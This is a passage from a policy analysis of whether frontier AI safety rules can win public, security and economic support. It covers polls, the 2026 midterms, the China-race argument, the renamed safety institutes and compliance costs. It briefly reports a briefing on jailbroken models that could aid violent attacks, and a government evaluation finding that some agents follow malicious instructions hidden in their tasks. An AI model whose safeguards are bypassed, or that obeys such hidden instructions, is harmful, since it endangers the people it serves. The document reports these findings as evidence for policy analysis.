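The conclusion of the product-safety argument has strong public support in Britain. In a YouGov online survey of 2,344 adults for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025, 87% said they would back a law requiring AI developers to prove their systems are safe before release, according to TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) adds that 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Safety Institute, 71% supported licensing and 60% supported prohibiting AI smarter than humans.

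A campaign group paid for this poll and chose which policies to ask about. As reported, the question about proof of safety didn't mention possible drawbacks, such as delays or useful products never reaching the market. ControlAI's research with YouGov also found 79% support for creating a UK AI regulator, according to García Martínez. Surveys by others confirm that most Britons want regulation, but the size of the majority varies with the question. In a 2024/25 survey reported by the research organisation NatCen, 72% supported laws on the use of AI but only 58% favoured an independent regulator. Diffusion found that 78% wanted the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) or a similar body to have real powers to make AI systems safe.

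Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. The share was 63% of adults in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 64% in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the October poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only around half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. The state committees that studied AI never discussed systems whose goals conflict with people's, even though most adults already think the government should keep AI under human control.

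People's answers about competition with China depend on whether they have to choose between speed and caution. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a December 2025 poll in which 1,001 registered voters chose between a careful approach that manages risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted in September 2026, in which respondents could favor both caution and staying ahead. The general preference was to slow down, and very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, so officials on either side of a vote on audits could quote the survey accurately.

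Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to make such trade-offs explicit. In this method, people compare invented proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. In December 2025, 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States compared pairs of regulatory proposals. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, gave authority to either government or technology firms, and operated either nationally or internationally.

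People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. Since people always had to choose one of two proposals, they picked safety-oriented proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation-oriented ones 44%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 87% in the YouGov poll, because the other features also affected each choice, but they suggest that the preference for safety is milder when people have to weigh it against something else they like.

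The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too small to be statistically significant. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety. Being on the left or the right made no difference. By contrast, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed an earlier German survey of 1,506 people, interviewed in June 2023, and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment. The two studies used different questions more than two years apart, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

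Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others. Many officials come from this group, so they may learn things about voters from polls that they wouldn't learn from their own circle. But the experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so it offers only indirect evidence of support for rules on frontier developers.

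### Why large majorities move few officials

The British government had seen the 87% figure but still had no AI bill. TIME reported in February 2025 that the Labour Party had promised new AI rules before the 2024 election, then repeatedly delayed them while it tried to revive a struggling economy.

Low salience explains much of this, since a voter can support safety testing without considering it when choosing a candidate. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in May 2026 which issue Congress should make its top priority, and 1% named AI. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% called AI the biggest issue facing the country and another 3% called it the second biggest. For the cost of living, the figures were 29% and 17%.

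Suppose 1% of a district's voters decide on the basis of AI, and they favour audits by four to one. Supporting audits would then win a candidate 0.8% of the vote and lose 0.2%, a net gain of 0.6 percentage points. That could decide a very close race, but most races are not that close, and a company that opposes audits may be willing to spend heavily against the candidate. The 80% who want the rule make it politically safer for an official to support it, but hardly any of them will vote against an official who ignores it.

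Congressional staff have a similar view of voters' priorities. In Punchbowl News's April 2026 survey, only 6% of senior staffers put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. Early in the year, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

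Polls that ask directly whether a candidate's position on AI would change someone's vote can overstate the issue's influence on votes. Toscano and Stone randomly varied the party and AI policy of an imaginary candidate and asked respondents whether the policy made them more or less likely to support that person. Voters in both parties favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates lost support if they backed preemption. Random assignment makes the answers good evidence of which positions voters prefer, but they are weak evidence of how many votes would change, because voters in a real campaign also consider inflation, immigration and other issues they care about.

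### AI in the 2026 midterms

AI mattered more in the November 2026 elections than the spring surveys had suggested, mostly because of data centres. More than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, according to the exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed having one in their own community. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns.

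AI was still some way from being voters' main issue. CBS News (2026) reported that when voters had to pick the single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters had said a month earlier that the economy was very important to their vote.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, argues that the data centre issue probably changed some votes. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their community. Of these opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic differences.

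This is suggestive, but the survey measured intentions three months before the election, and some people may have turned against data centres because they already disliked President Trump, who campaigned for them. The exit polls also show that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted Republican. The ballot measures are clearer evidence, because people voted directly on data centres. Of the 41 measures to limit construction, 40 passed, including an outright ban in Ohio.

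Data centres have a direct link to daily life that frontier safety rules lack. When people in the August survey explained their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% higher utility bills. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers, including one who wanted the technology "proven safe" before any massive deployment. That last group might welcome audits, but audits won't lower electricity bills. The researchers conclude that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to put AI regulation on the agenda of the new Congress. But Democrats could satisfy most of these voters with rules about where companies build data centres and who pays for the power, without regulating the models themselves.

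## Does a national security argument help or hurt safety rules?

A national security argument can help safety rules because few people vote on AI safety, and security officials don't wait for voters to raise a threat. Governments already employ people to stop cyberattacks, biological weapons and foreign spying, all of which frontier models could make worse. An advocate who links a safety rule to one of these threats can take the rule to an official who works on that threat. But opponents of safety rules also appeal to national security. They argue that if a country's security depends on leading the world in AI, any rule that slows its developers helps China.

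### Three threats and the agencies that handle them

Of the three threats, cyberattack has the most direct link to safety rules. A developer that tests whether its new model can break into computer systems learns what attackers could do with the model before they have access to it. The developer can limit who uses the model and warn the people who run vulnerable systems. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps power companies, hospitals and other essential services defend themselves. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects military and intelligence networks, and the Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates policy from the White House. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does similar work in Britain.

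The link to biological weapons has more steps, since a worrying test result helps only if the developer adds safeguards that work. Even without safeguards, an attacker would need materials, equipment and practical skill. An advocate in Washington also has several offices to persuade, because the FBI investigates suspected attacks while the health, defence and homeland security departments share the preparation for outbreaks.

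Theft of model weights is a problem for counterintelligence, which in the United States is mainly the FBI's work. The Commerce Department restricts exports of the advanced chips that rivals need to train their own models. Audits can help protect weights, but they do much less against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the answers of a better one without access to its weights. A White House memo in April 2026 accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. An advocate who says that audits will stop China from copying American AI is therefore overpromising.

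### A briefing book for security officials

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* is an eight-page briefing book for policymakers, made with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. It uses a framework security officials already know, dividing risk into threat (who might attack, and with what abilities), vulnerability (where a system could fail) and consequence (how much damage would follow).

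Its main example is a cyberattack. AI tools speed up studying a target and writing attack code, so attackers need less time, money and expertise. Essential services depend on complicated software, and their staff can fall for deceptive messages. The damage may then spread from one system to another, and in an international crisis a government could misread the attack and escalate.

The same framework helps show what an audit can do about weight theft. The threat is a foreign intelligence service, the vulnerability is any weakness in the developer's security, and the consequence is whatever the service does with the stolen model. An audit reduces the vulnerability, but it won't deter the service from trying or limit the damage once it has the model.

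The booklet describes three views of AI: that it is mostly hype, that it is a powerful but "normal" technology that institutions will absorb over decades, and that it could become superintelligent. Its recommendations, which include more realistic testing, incident reporting and faster work on defences, are meant to make sense under all three, so readers don't have to believe that people could lose control of AI. It also suggests questions for officials to ask anyone who brings them a proposal, so advocates would benefit from preparing answers. For example, officials might ask what evidence would change the person's mind and whether it is likely to arrive before the policy window closes.

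The booklet would be less useful to an official who has to vote next week, because it discusses no particular bill and doesn't estimate what its recommendations would cost. It does suggest that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, should lead on matters such as model security and incident reporting.

### Two technical findings that reached governments

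In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. The briefings covered how the companies' new models could affect the security of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic had kept its Mythos Preview model from the public, while OpenAI had chosen to give different users different levels of access to its GPT-5.4-Cyber model.

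Committee members talked more about another briefing around the same time, on "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards have been bypassed. They saw how such models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters that it was "very scary" and that the models needed guardrails to keep children safe. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said Congress was "light years behind".

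A demonstration like this can replace several steps in an argument. The members had just seen what a model might do, so nobody had to explain it to them. But these were comments to reporters straight after the briefing, and we can't tell from them whether either man went on to support a particular rule. Ogles also said that most of what he saw was available off the shelf, which audits of a few large developers wouldn't change.

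The second finding was about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and kept their methods secret. The weaknesses don't affect the government's post-quantum standards, a newer kind of cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned before.

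Officials had already responded on 2 December, when CISA, the NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director acknowledged the discoveries and said they posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The NSA told them to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

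The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC kept its existing deadline, the end of 2030 for the most important systems, but Whitehouse warned organisations that the deadline was not optional. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called cybersecurity a matter for today (CNA, *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*). Earlier that week, he had also spoken of the risk of significant harm if AI escaped human control.

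Governments already had a remedy, which helped. President Trump had signed an executive order in June 2026 to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream was ready when the problem arrived, so the discovery gave officials a reason to carry out their existing plans sooner.

But they asked the owners of computer systems to upgrade, rather than placing new duties on AI developers. The government had learned of the weaknesses only because two companies tested their models and chose to report what they found. An advocate can fairly use this to argue for making both testing and reporting compulsory, but the law would need careful wording, because a duty to report accidents might not cover a discovery made in a test that went as planned.

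The case also supports a rule on securing developers' systems because, as CBS News points out, thieves might steal any code-breaking method that an AI company discovers. The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* argues that governments need to be able to assess powerful open-weight models themselves before developers release them for anyone to download.

Secrecy makes such findings harder to use in public. Whitehouse heard about the affected algorithms through classified channels and wouldn't name them. Withholding the names may well be wise, but an advocate outside government then can't point to the details to show why a particular rule would help.

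### The China-race argument

Officials who accept that AI matters for national security may still oppose safety rules, and for that very reason. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulation. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson were still using the China argument in September 2026. It has three premises and a conclusion:

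1. Safety rules would slow American developers by enough to matter.
2. China would not slow down too.
3. A lead in AI gives a country lasting security.
4. Safety rules would therefore make the United States less secure.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because safety rules may also prevent attacks and thefts. The argument needs a fourth premise, that losing some of the lead would harm security more than the rules would help it.

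*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) rejects the national security argument for giving up safety oversight now in the hope of winning the AI race and dealing with the risks later. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that when each country adopts it out of fear of the other, both become less safe.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) heard the opposing view in June 2025, at a hearing recorded in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

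#### Do safety rules slow developers by enough to matter?

Representative Johnson, a committee member (not the Speaker), asked whether putting safety first could make the country lose the race. Clark said his company had seen no trade-off so far and compared safety features to seat belts, which help sell cars. Mahnken answered "Absolutely" when asked whether too much emphasis on safety could reduce speed.

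Both can be right, depending on the rule. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and a rule delays the release of each new model by two weeks without slowing research. Their lead in released models falls to five and a half months and stays there. If a rule instead slows research by 5%, they lose about 1.2 months over two years, and the loss keeps growing. The Illinois audit doesn't delay releases, though it takes staff time. Requiring government approval before release could reduce the lead far more.

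Abiri argues that good regulation can even speed companies up. One of his examples is the US drug regulator, whose median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. But this compares a slow regulator with a faster one, so it doesn't show that drug companies would take longer with no regulator. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules impose real costs, so his evidence better supports the claim that delay is avoidable than the claim that it never happens.

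#### Would China carry on regardless?

China already regulates its AI developers. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to register their algorithms and pass security assessments before offering many generative AI services to the public. Abiri reports that these requirements delayed a chatbot from Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, by about six months, though later models passed within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

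However, the Baidu case supports the first premise of the argument Abiri is attacking, because it shows that requiring approval before release can delay a model by half a year. China's rules also serve the government's own purposes, such as making models follow "core socialist values". Clark told the committee that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had the same dangerous abilities as American ones but lacked the safeguards. He works for a competitor, but his claim fits Abiri's account of what the Chinese rules are for.

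None of this shows what China would do if the United States adopted stricter rules, which is what the premise is about. China's leaders talk about AI's risks, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping warned the party of "unprecedented" ones, but they also oppose any international framework that might hold back China's progress. Beall suggested narrow talks with China on very powerful AI, provided each side could verify what the other was doing.

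Beall also pointed out that a race depends on relative speed. If the United States slowed China down, for instance with tighter controls on chips, it could adopt safety rules and keep its lead without any Chinese cooperation. How strict those rules could be depends on how well the controls work, and Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had taken some 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in the previous year.

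#### Does a lead last, and does it bring security?

Abiri's best evidence shows how quickly leads disappear. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted more than ten times as much private investment. Leads shrink because researchers change jobs, companies publish their methods, and competitors learn to do the same work with fewer chips.

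These figures are old by the standards of AI. They may also understate the American lead, because companies don't put their strongest internal models on a public website, and scores on an easy test bunch together near the top. But the figures show that money and chips didn't guarantee a wide gap.

People who think the race is real can answer that a short lead might still be decisive. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told the hearing that the first country to build artificial superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. Abiri's figures don't rule this out, since they come from a period when people did most of the research.

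In the cryptography case, American companies found the weaknesses first, as far as anyone has said publicly, and that short lead gave defenders time to act. Anthropic and OpenAI noted in their statement that other countries also have research labs and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But the lead was useful because the companies tested their models before release, told the government and guarded the results. If they had released the models untested or let someone steal them, attackers could have had the same head start.

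Abiri makes this point more generally, arguing that without rules, a country's own companies spread dangerous capabilities to its enemies. He cites a report by the research organisation RAND that language models can help people with less expertise attempt the steps of making known biological agents. However, his claim that capabilities spread within months also counts against safety rules. If an attacker can soon download a foreign model that is just as capable, safeguards on American models delay the attacker by only those months. Whether that delay justifies the safeguards depends on what defenders do with the time.

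#### Which rules survive the argument?

The witnesses who took the race most seriously still wanted some safety measures. Asked what mistakes Congress might make, Mahnken named leaving everything to the free market first and overregulation second. Beall wanted deregulation and faster adoption, but he asked for a classified programme to test models for weapons risks and loss of control. He saw two races, one against China for commercial and military advantage and another against time, to prepare for AI that people may not be able to control. He and Clark both warned that an accident in the absence of rules could lead to overregulation.

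An advocate can get support for testing and securing model weights without winning the argument about China. Someone who believes the US is in a race with China has a strong reason to protect weights, because a theft could wipe out the American lead overnight. Requiring approval before release is harder to reconcile with that race, and a pause that binds only American companies is harder still. The national security argument therefore narrows what an advocate can ask for, and some people would say it rules out the measures that matter most.

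### Do security arguments weaken safety standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that national security arguments have lowered the standard of safety. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought engineers should estimate how much risk a technology carries, and society should decide through democratic institutions how much to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

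In this tradition, engineers measure a system against a numerical target. For example, they rate protective systems by how often they fail when needed, and the strictest of four levels allows at most one failure in 10,000. A safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, then has to show that the system is safe enough for a particular use and setting.

Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable in the safety frameworks of frontier developers. The frameworks include goals such as not causing "large-scale catastrophe", but don't say what counts as one or how unlikely it has to be. In their view, fear of China and of speculative catastrophes has let companies choose their own limits, a decision that belongs to the public.

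Their main concern is military use. A test of whether a model can help a novice build a weapon doesn't show whether it can translate an intercepted phone call accurately or tell a soldier from a civilian. Commercial models also give an enemy new ways to attack, such as tampering with training data. Yet they write that the US Defense Department has judged models by their general capabilities and moved on to rapid experimentation. Adopting AI quickly to stay ahead of China could make armed forces easier for China to attack.

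This is a good reason not to treat a passed capability test as clearance for military use, but it is less convincing as a case against capability tests themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West regard many of the dangers that companies test for as speculative, but the tests behind the December disclosures found weaknesses real enough for two governments to act on. A failure rate for misuse is also hard to estimate, because attackers change their methods. Officials can require capability tests for models that anyone might misuse, and stricter tests for each military use.

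Starr was setting limits for nuclear power during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry doesn't force a country to abandon safety standards. The comparison with AI is imperfect because limits on power stations didn't slow the production of bombs, whereas a rule on frontier models would apply to the technology that the United States and China are racing to build.

### The renamed institutes

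Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and renamed them in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse.

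Much of the institute's earlier work fitted the new name, since it had tested models for cyber and biological risks from the start. It also kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems acting as people intend. The change was at most a small setback for advocates worried about catastrophic risk, and a larger one for anyone who wanted the institute to study discrimination.

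The American institute was renamed CAISI in June 2025, losing the word "safety" from its name. It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had too often been used as a pretext for regulation. CAISI's new remit was to be industry's main government contact for testing, to evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to examine foreign adversaries' AI systems. It also had to guard against what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

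At the hearing later that month, Clark asked Congress to fund more testing through CAISI, including tests for behaviour that might lead to a loss of control. He also wanted closer study of Chinese models. In an evaluation published that September, CAISI found that AI agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

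That result gives the government a security reason to measure how well safeguards work, and the same tests can expose weak safeguards in American models. But an institute that also has to promote its country's industry may be less eager to publish those results. The new names helped both institutes keep testing under governments that had lost interest in "safety", but didn't give either institute the power to make a developer hand over a model or fix the weaknesses it found.

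## Can safety rules be defended as good for economic competitiveness?

Officials who care most about growth tend to assume that safety rules get in its way, and this isn't only a Republican view. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, which the governor vetoed. Eight Democratic members of Congress had written to him that they feared for the state's "innovation economy", as the AI Now Institute recounts.

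A safety rule is good for competitiveness if a country's companies sell more, or produce more from the same resources, than they would without it. This could happen in at least five ways. Buyers might adopt AI more readily if they trust it, clear duties might make investment less risky, an audit industry might grow, certified models might sell better abroad, and the country might avoid an accident that turns the public against AI. Advocates often merge these arguments into the claim that safety is good for business, but some are much stronger than others.

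### Trust and adoption

According to this argument, a safety rule makes developers more careful, buyers hear that they are more careful and believe it, and some buyers who had held off using AI start to use it and become more productive.

Economic theory suggests that the market might need help rewarding safety, because buyers can't inspect a model's safeguards. If they can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they won't pay extra for care, and the careful developer loses money on it. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013), a review of research on environmental rules, describes the same problem with clean products. A green label that buyers trust lets cleaner firms earn back what they spent. An independent audit could do the same for careful AI developers.

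Car makers' experience with seat belts shows that safety sells only some of the time. According to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), Ford offered belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over Chevrolet. Three years later Volvo made the three-point belt standard, and it went on to become one of the best-known names in the industry. AI safety measures may be harder to sell than seat belts, because few customers will ever read an audit summary, while drivers can see a belt and know what it is for.

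Evidence from data protection is modest too. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that researchers have linked some privacy rules to small gains in consumer trust. But *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) says the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has not produced the thriving European privacy technology industry that lawmakers wanted.

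The weakest step in this argument for frontier rules is the claim that they would persuade hesitant buyers. A law firm that hesitates to use a chatbot is probably worried about invented court cases and leaked client files. An audit of how the developer manages catastrophic risk addresses neither concern. The argument would work better for a rule on accuracy or data protection.

### Legal certainty

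Companies that don't know what the law will require may put off investing, especially if they can't get their money back. A clear rule removes that uncertainty, so they invest sooner. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen consider this effect of uncertainty one of the most consistent findings in research on regulation, and much better supported than any general claim that regulation helps or harms innovation.

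The best example comes from medical technology. In the United States, a company with the first device of a new kind spends about a third longer in the approval process than the companies that follow it. The delay shrinks when the regulator publishes objective guidance.

However, this is a delay in getting a regulator's approval, so the example shows only that clear regulation is better than vague regulation. A company that needs no approval doesn't face the delay. An advocate therefore has to show that AI developers face legal uncertainty even without a safety law. They do face some, since a court could find a developer negligent after an accident, and nobody knows yet what precautions a court would expect. A safety law reduces this uncertainty only if complying with it counts in the developer's favour in court.

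A badly drafted law can add to legal uncertainty. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, complained that an early version of New York's RAISE Act required an independent audit but also banned the release of "unreasonably" risky models, so a developer could pass the audit and still not know whether it was allowed to release its model. Legal certainty is a good argument for precise, stable rules and for a single national law over fifty state ones, but a weaker argument for having a rule at all.

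### An audit industry

If the law makes developers buy audits, companies will set up to sell them and hire people to do the work. The British government is keen on this idea. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies that test, audit or certify AI systems. It values their output at £1.01 billion in 2024 and says it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes barriers to the wider use of AI. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* gives a more cautious figure of £6.53 billion, which assumes that recent growth continues and many barriers remain. The industry would have to grow by just over 18% a year to reach the lower figure and by about 30% a year to reach the higher one.

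Most of this has little to do with frontier models. If eight frontier developers each paid £1 million a year for an audit, the total would be less than 1% of what the British industry already produces.

The money auditors earn from safety rules comes from developers. A law requiring companies to repaint their offices every month would create jobs for painters, but it wouldn't make the country richer. Audits add to national wealth if they prevent harm that would cost more than the audits, or if foreign companies buy them. Britain, which has many professional services firms and few frontier developers, might gain from selling audits abroad. For the United States, the audit industry is a small side benefit at most.

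### Sales abroad

Meyers and de Streel, whose project was supported by Amazon, Microsoft and others, give the best example of a rule that helped a country's exporters. In the 1990s, the European Union required mobile networks to use a common standard, GSM. Nokia and Ericsson had worked closely on the standard, and they became world leaders in network equipment while American companies were still competing over several standards. Europe's carbon prices may have given its green technology companies a similar head start.

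AI safety rules don't make products compatible with each other, as GSM did. Equipment built to a shared standard works with other equipment built to it, so each country that adopts the standard enlarges the market. An audited model works no better abroad than an unaudited one, so the audit helps sell it there only if foreign buyers want audited models.

Meyers and de Streel also find that Europe has often exported its digital rules without producing globally competitive companies. Other countries copy the rules, or foreign companies follow them everywhere for convenience, a pattern called the Brussels Effect. Companies from any country can then win sales by complying. Arbel notes that when the United States gave tax advantages to energy-efficient appliances, Korean manufacturers redesigned theirs to qualify.

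According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, companies offering the most advanced models in the EU, including American developers, have had to assess risks and report incidents since August 2025. Because these developers already have to do this, an American law with the same requirements would cost them little extra, but it wouldn't open a market that was closed to them.

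### Accidents and the nuclear comparison

The fifth argument is that a modest rule today would protect the industry from the public backlash that a serious accident could cause against AI as a whole. After such an accident, lawmakers might overregulate, as Anthropic's Jack Clark warned Congress, and customers might leave careful developers along with careless ones.

Advocates often point to Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Little radiation escaped, and researchers have found no clear harm to the health of people nearby. But the regulator stopped issuing licences for a time and then demanded changes to equipment and training, which made unfinished plants slower and more expensive to build. It did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012.

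American nuclear power was in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the accident alone doesn't explain its decline. Orders for reactors peaked around 1973 and then collapsed. After that year's oil crisis, electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, borrowing became more expensive, and construction costs were already rising. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974, including those ordered years before the accident. They did finish many older projects, so the number of working reactors kept rising until about 1990. France used the same general type of reactor and opened most of its plants after the accident.

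Early regulation may have contributed to the decline as well. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, write that researchers in the 1950s were working on dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven" designs, and safety rules came to favour those designs too. The world ended up with light water reactors, which even then were not considered the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. An official told this history as a warning about accidents could just as easily take it as a warning about rules.

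Three Mile Island therefore supports the limited claim that an accident can make an industry's existing problems much worse. It also suggests that the damage falls mainly on the country where the accident happens, which would make prevention good for competitiveness. But an accident can also damage the industry in other countries. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed its reactors because of the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union, which no Italian safety rule could have prevented.

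Still, the accident argument is probably the best of the five, because a cheap rule doesn't have to achieve much to be worth its cost. Suppose an accident would cost American AI companies $100 billion, and a rule costs them $10 million a year in staff time and fees. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by 0.01 percentage points. If the rule also delays new models, raising its total cost to $5 billion a year, it would have to lower the chance by five percentage points, which is possible only if the chance was already at least 5%. Nobody knows how much an audit lowers the chance, so the argument depends heavily on what the rule costs.

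### What frontier rules cost

The most detailed cost estimate is in the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that favours stronger rules. It covers the strictest version of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models then under negotiation. The analysis assumes that a developer would add a team of five for at least three months to test each model, pay for outside evaluations (including a second after failing the first), and keep technical documentation and a quality management system. The table gives the results for two sizes of model, measured by the number of computing operations used in training.

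| | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | about €0.8 million | about €1.4 million |
| Investment needed for the model | about €61 million | about €2 billion |
| Compliance as share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

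The larger model is at the size where the American state laws begin to apply. The percentages understate compliance's share of the cost, because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips, which a developer will reuse for other models. If it had counted only a tenth of the hardware price for the larger model, compliance would be about 0.6% of the model's cost, which is eight times the published share but still small.

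The best-known estimate of the work required by New York's RAISE Act comes from a critic, Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rinehart had several language models read the June 2025 version of the bill and estimate the hours compliance would take. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The method is rough, and lawmakers have since amended the act. Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that the law's costs would be unpredictable. But even 2,810 hours at $300 an hour would cost $843,000, which is 0.17% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for most of the act's duties.

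Cost estimates for SB 53, the law California passed in 2025 after the veto of SB 1047, are harder to find. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis covers costs to the state, several of which it describes as unknown but potentially significant. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that the law applies to about five to eight companies and that much of it legally requires them to do what they already claim to do. The additional cost to those companies is therefore probably low.

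Opponents of regulation can find much larger figures. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could make up as much as 17% of the total cost of an AI system, or €400,000 for some types. These estimates cover AI systems in general, many of which are far cheaper than a frontier model. €400,000 is 20% of the budget of a €2 million product, but only 0.02% of the budget of a €2 billion one. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, warns that small businesses in California will pay nearly $16,000 a year, but that figure comes from privacy and cybersecurity rules. An official who hears that AI regulation is expensive should ask which rules the figure covers and which companies would pay.

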